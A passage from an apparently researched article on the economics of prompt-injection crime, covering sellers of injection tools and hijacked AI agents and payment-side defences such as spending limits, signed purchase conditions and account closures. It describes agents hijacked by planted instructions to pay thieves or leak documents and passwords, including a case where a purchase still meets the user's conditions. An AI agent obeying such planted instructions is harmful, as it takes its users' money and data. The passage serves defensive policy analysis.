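| Action against Huione | Mostly victims' money, during laundering | Its Telegram marketplace closed | Tudou Guarantee and other networks |
| Refusal to pay ransoms | Victims' money | Share paying fell to 28.8% in 2025 | Larger demands and more attacks |

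Blocking payments from customers hurts the seller directly, but a service can run on little revenue. Asylum Stresser launched more than 480,000 attacks in 18 months on total revenue of about $35,000. Blocking payments from victims makes every tool that depends on them less valuable, no matter who sells it.

Investigators can learn from customers' payments even if nobody blocks them. Chainalysis found that increases in payments to access brokers usually come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and in victims posted on leak sites. If investigators knew which addresses belonged to sellers of injections, a similar increase might be an early sign that customers were preparing to use them.

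### Payments for hijacked agents

PayPal could probably do to a seller of hijacked agents what it did to booters. The reseller in the Bizarre Bazaar operation, silver.inc, accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, which suggests some of its customers still wanted a familiar way to pay. If PayPal closed the account, experienced criminals would use cryptocurrency and some beginners would give up. A commodity service is meant for beginners, so losing them could keep the trade small. But Proofpoint found injection generators on closed forums, whose members probably already know how to pay in cryptocurrency.

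Spending limits on agents would instead reduce how much a thief could take from each victim. Unit 42 found a PayPal page requesting $5,000. If every agent could pay strangers at most $50, the thief behind that page would need 100 successful hijackings to collect the same amount. At a success rate of 1%, the thief's instructions would have to reach 10,000 agents able to pay. All the payments would also go to one account, which PayPal could freeze.

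Some payment rules already work this way. In the European Union, a customer usually has to confirm an online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval applies only to that amount and recipient. A hijacked agent that changed the recipient would need a new approval. Banks can skip the check for payments of up to €30, but only until these add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. A thief could therefore take small sums from many people more easily than a large sum from one.

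In 2025, payment and technology companies began designing limits specifically for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user digitally sign either an exact purchase or conditions under which the agent may buy something later. Stripe and OpenAI introduced a payment token that works only with a chosen seller, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time. Neither design depends on the model recognising a hostile instruction.

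The conditions still have to be narrow. If a user authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 from any shop, a planted instruction could send it to a thief's shop, where a worthless pair costs $119, and the purchase would meet every condition. But the shop would need an account to take card payments, and customers would ask their banks to reverse the charges. The thief would then have the same trouble keeping a bank as the spammers' programmes did.

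It is less clear who would bear the loss. American law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but the protection can be weaker if they gave somebody else the means to pay. Lawmakers or courts may have to decide how the law applies to an agent that followed a stranger's instructions. If banks have to refund the money, they will have a strong reason to insist on low limits on what agents can spend.

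Agents that pay in cryptocurrency would give thieves a way around the card system. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. The stablecoin's issuer might freeze stolen coins if it learned of the theft in time, but the victim couldn't reverse the payment as a card customer can. Any limit on payments would have to be in the wallet, outside the model's control, and apply before the money left.

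None of these limits would stop a hijacked agent from sending out documents or passwords, which Proofpoint's samples of injection tools were designed to steal. Buyers would still have to sell what they stole or extort money from its owners, who are increasingly unwilling to pay.
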